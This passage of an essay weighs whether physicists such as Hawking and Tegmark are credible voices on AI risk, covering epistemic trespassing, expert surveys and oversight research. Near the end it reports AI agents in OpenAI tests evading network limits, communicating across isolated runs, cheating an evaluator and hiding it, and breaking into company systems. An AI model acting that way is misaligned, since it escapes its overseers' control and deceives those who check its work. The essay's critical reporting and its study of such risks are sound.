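Omohundro still maintains that any safety method able to withstand powerful AI must use formal proof, because such an AI would find the flaws in anything unproven. The argument is persuasive for software, where an attacker can try millions of inputs and needs only one to work. But it does not establish his and Tegmark's 2023 claim that proofs are "the only path to controllable AGI". A proof about a physical system is only as good as its assumptions, and people can gain confidence in those only through experiment, monitoring and attempts to break the system. Ammann herself recommends using proofs as one of several methods.

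She also limits the approach to AI that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might find a cause missing from everyone's model. It could not do what is provably impossible, but it could get around a proof by finding a false assumption in it.

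## Whether physicists are credible authorities on AI risk

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticised Tegmark's plan for provably safe AI on its merits. Other critics doubt that physicists should be advising anyone about AI in the first place. In July 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told TechCrunch that Hawking and Rees had something in common: "they don't work in AI themselves." People who did, he said, knew how hard it was to get anything to work well enough to sell. (Rees was an odd example, since he worries more about terrorists and laboratory accidents than about rogue machines.)

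Brooks's complaint conflates the questions of whether the physicists were right, whether they knew enough to be confident, and whether it helped that they were the ones speaking. The answers can differ because people are sometimes right by luck, and a badly informed celebrity can still draw attention to a real problem.

### The critics

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too distant for anyone to work on usefully.

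Oren Etzioni tried to show that most experts agreed by polling fellows of the AAAI, AI's main scientific society. He published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25 per cent answered "never". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and a danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for.

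LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that developers would not build a system they realised was unsafe. That assumes they can recognise the danger in time and that competition won't keep them from stopping. Four leading companies have since weakened or dropped promises to stop unilaterally.

Ng, Etzioni and LeCun all have far more experience of building AI than Hawking had, but their arguments are about timelines and engineering, and would be just as good or bad coming from a physicist. Some physicists agree with them. David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, wrote in Aeon in 2012 that the laws of physics imply AGI must be possible, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He did not expect AGIs to be more dangerous than people. In August 2023 Michio Kaku called chatbots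 glorified tape recorders. Deutsch and Hawking accepted the same physics but drew mostly different conclusions about AI, so physics evidently does little to answer this question.

### When an outsider should be less confident

The philosopher Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, names the fault Brooks complained about. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in another, where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. Studies found that the treatment did not work as he had said. Pauling's fame was no evidence of whether he understood medicine, and the same is true of Hawking's fame and AI.

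But many questions, including AI risk, belong to several fields at once. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes evidence from geology, palaeontology and climate science. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to say whether a trained network has goals nobody intended, but they have no special knowledge of how governments and competing companies will behave. LeCun is outside his field too when he predicts that companies would not build an unsafe system.

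Ballantyne objects to experts' confident opinions on such questions more than to their investigating them. An outsider can still learn the other field, address only the part of the question that falls within their own, or make a conditional claim, such as "if the other field shows this, then that follows".

By this standard, Hawking and his co-authors did fairly well in 2014. Their firmest claim was that physics allows machines to out-think brains, and they left open whether people could control such machines. Tegmark's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of losing control is much harder to defend, because it is a confident answer to the whole question.

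Ballantyne thinks trespassers rarely have a good excuse. They might argue that the other field has no relevant evidence, which is untrue of machine learning, or that their own field settles the matter, though physics settles only that thinking machines are possible. He expects them to argue most often that their skills carry over to the other field.

Psychologists have tested when knowledge carries over to a new task. In 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. The boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. Their knowledge carried over because the new task had the same underlying structure. When two tasks differ more, people often fail to use what they know or apply it where it doesn't fit. Incompetent people also tend not to notice their incompetence, so Ballantyne wants to see a record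 of good judgement in the new field.

Some physicists have a record of successful work in AI. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both trained as theoretical physicists, led a 2020 study showing that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Physicists often look for regularities like this, and AI companies have spent enormous sums relying on this one. But Kaplan and McCandlish had moved into AI and learned the field, so their success adds little to the credibility of an astronomer who writes a newspaper article about AI without having done the same.

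Other writers are less strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, though they must know whom to defer to and how. The economist Noah Smith asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Those boundaries are blurred in AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Hinton for their work on neural networks, and both worry about where the technology is going.

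Ballantyne advises that perhaps "we should never trespass alone", and the physicists mostly followed this advice. Russell co-wrote the 2014 article, and leading AI researchers filled the organising committee in Puerto Rico. Hawking did worse on his own, and never answered Felten's objection to the intelligence explosion.

### Tegmark's second career

Tegmark was still known as a cosmologist when he signed the 2014 article. His group has since published regularly at the main machine-learning conferences. Besides its work on physics formulas and language models' maps, it introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in 2024. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a signal by a number, and each artificial neuron then applies a fixed curve to the total. The new design instead gives each connection its own adjustable curve, which people can plot and sometimes recognise as a familiar function,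 such as a sine or a square. Tegmark also helped show that sparse autoencoders were less useful than many had hoped, although this was a setback for his own plan to make networks readable.

So Brooks's objection no longer applies to him, but that doesn't show that his research supports the 90 per cent figure. The most relevant paper is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which he and three colleagues had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap between the systems in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player scores about ten times as many points as the weaker one. At that gap, the supervisor's success rate was 52 per cent in the debate game but only 9 to 14 per cent in the other three.

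This is a good reason to doubt that people could supervise a much more capable system, and it is probably the closest thing to a measurement supporting Tegmark's estimate. But each game assumes that the stronger system is trying to win, so the experiment cannot measure how often a real system would try to deceive its supervisors. The probability of losing control depends just as much on how often that happens.

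### What AI researchers believe

Defenders of the physicists often point out that some of the scientists who created modern AI now agree with them. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes the three as the most cited living scientists in the field.

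Their agreement makes the physicists' conclusion more credible, but it doesn't show that the physicists had good grounds in 2014. Hinton changed his mind in 2023 largely because language models had become so capable, and Hawking had no such evidence. Hinton's estimates of the risk also vary, despite his expertise. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as suggesting a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent.

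Other experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio at 20 per cent and LeCun at under 0.01 per cent, at least a 2,000-fold difference, though the two shared a Turing Award. Ballantyne's definition helps to explain this, because it requires an expert to have enough evidence to answer a question reliably, and nobody has that for machines that do not exist yet. Everyone, including LeCun, therefore has reason to be modest.

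Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary AI researchers think. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, which Katja Grace and her colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is higher because some people gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

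The median respondent's estimate of 5 per cent was far from both camps, at least 500 times LeCun's figure and about an eighteenth of Tegmark's.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He read the questions and declined.

He complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answers critics of her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey. The low response rate, about 14 per cent, is a weakness whoever is right about the wording.

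In a University College London survey from June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent. Of the 4,260 researchers in the final sample, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

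The two surveys are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Also, only about one in twenty of those invited finished the London survey, and it predates two years of rapid progress.

More recent surveys suggest growing concern. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10 per cent or more. However, they were specialists in AI risk, and a catastrophe need not be existential. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result is much closer to the Future of Life Institute's position than anything Etzioni found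 in 2016.

Insiders may have been slow to speak up partly out of habit. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the field became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising too much. Outsiders had no such reputation to protect. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research predicting that people one step removed from a technology will be more certain about it than those who work on it. Tegmark's critics could fairly say this describes him in 2014.

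### How the predictions turned out

The physicists made few dated predictions about AI, so there is little to check against events. Their ally Musk was more specific, writing in November 2014 that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Nothing on the scale he feared had happened by the end of 2024.

Sceptics made some bad predictions too. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text alone would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about such situations. Etzioni's respondents did better on timing, since no machine met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence by September 2026. But by then AI had begun to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and Ng's comparison with Mars looked badly dated.

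Direct evidence now supports the second premise of the physicists' argument, that capable systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July 2026 got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. People stopped them, so the incident does not show that humans cannot control such systems, but an international scientific panel concluded that it gives no assurance about more capable ones.

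Some sceptics still reject the whole scenario. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The physicists' record looks good on direction, but it is too early to judge it on speed and scale.

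### A different kind of expertise

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take AI seriously but doubt that superintelligence would transform the world by itself. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change much more slowly. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however fast an AI designs it. They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both believe superintelligence would sweep such obstacles aside. They do not name Tegmark, but he is a good example of these critics.

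They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This matters because the intelligence explosion depends on AI doing research, much of which is open-ended.

If they are right, the most important knowledge is about how institutions work, and neither physicists nor AI engineers have much of it. Kapoor and colleagues want alignment to be one defence among many, and call society's resilience the most neglected. Rees, who fears for power grids and networks, would probably agree. But slow institutions are less reassuring if a system can ignore them, and the agents at OpenAI left their test environment without permission.

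### Did it help that physicists were speaking?

The physicists' fame drew attention to their warnings, but there is little evidence about whether it changed minds. The best-documented test is a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Tegmark and Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. Mitchell had written in the New York Times in 2019 that a machine could not be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to understand what people meant. In Toronto she called the danger speculative and said that earlier fears about technology had been overblown.

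Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with Tegmark and Bengio that AI poses an existential threat, and afterwards about 64 per cent did, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organisers award victory to whichever side gains votes, even though most of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point shift among people who had bought tickets is very weak evidence of how persuasive a physicist is.

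There seems to be no major survey of whether people trust physicists on AI. The nearest evidence is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, similar to their confidence in the military and higher than their confidence in most technology companies. Academics like Hawking and Rees may have benefited from this trust, but the survey did not distinguish between physicists and computer scientists.

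O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few prominent voices have narrowed the public debate to extreme promises and threats, and that this may discourage people from taking part. Physicists helped narrow the debate, though by 2023 the heads of AI companies were doing at least as much to narrow it.

AI researchers now give these warnings themselves. Kaplan, the former physicist, and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. In September Evan Hubinger, who tests alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who won one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. A poll later that month found that about two-thirds of Americans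 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Hubinger and Christiano work in AI, so critics can't dismiss them as outsiders. Critics can instead point out that many insiders stand to make money from the technology, an objection that never applied to Hawking or Rees.
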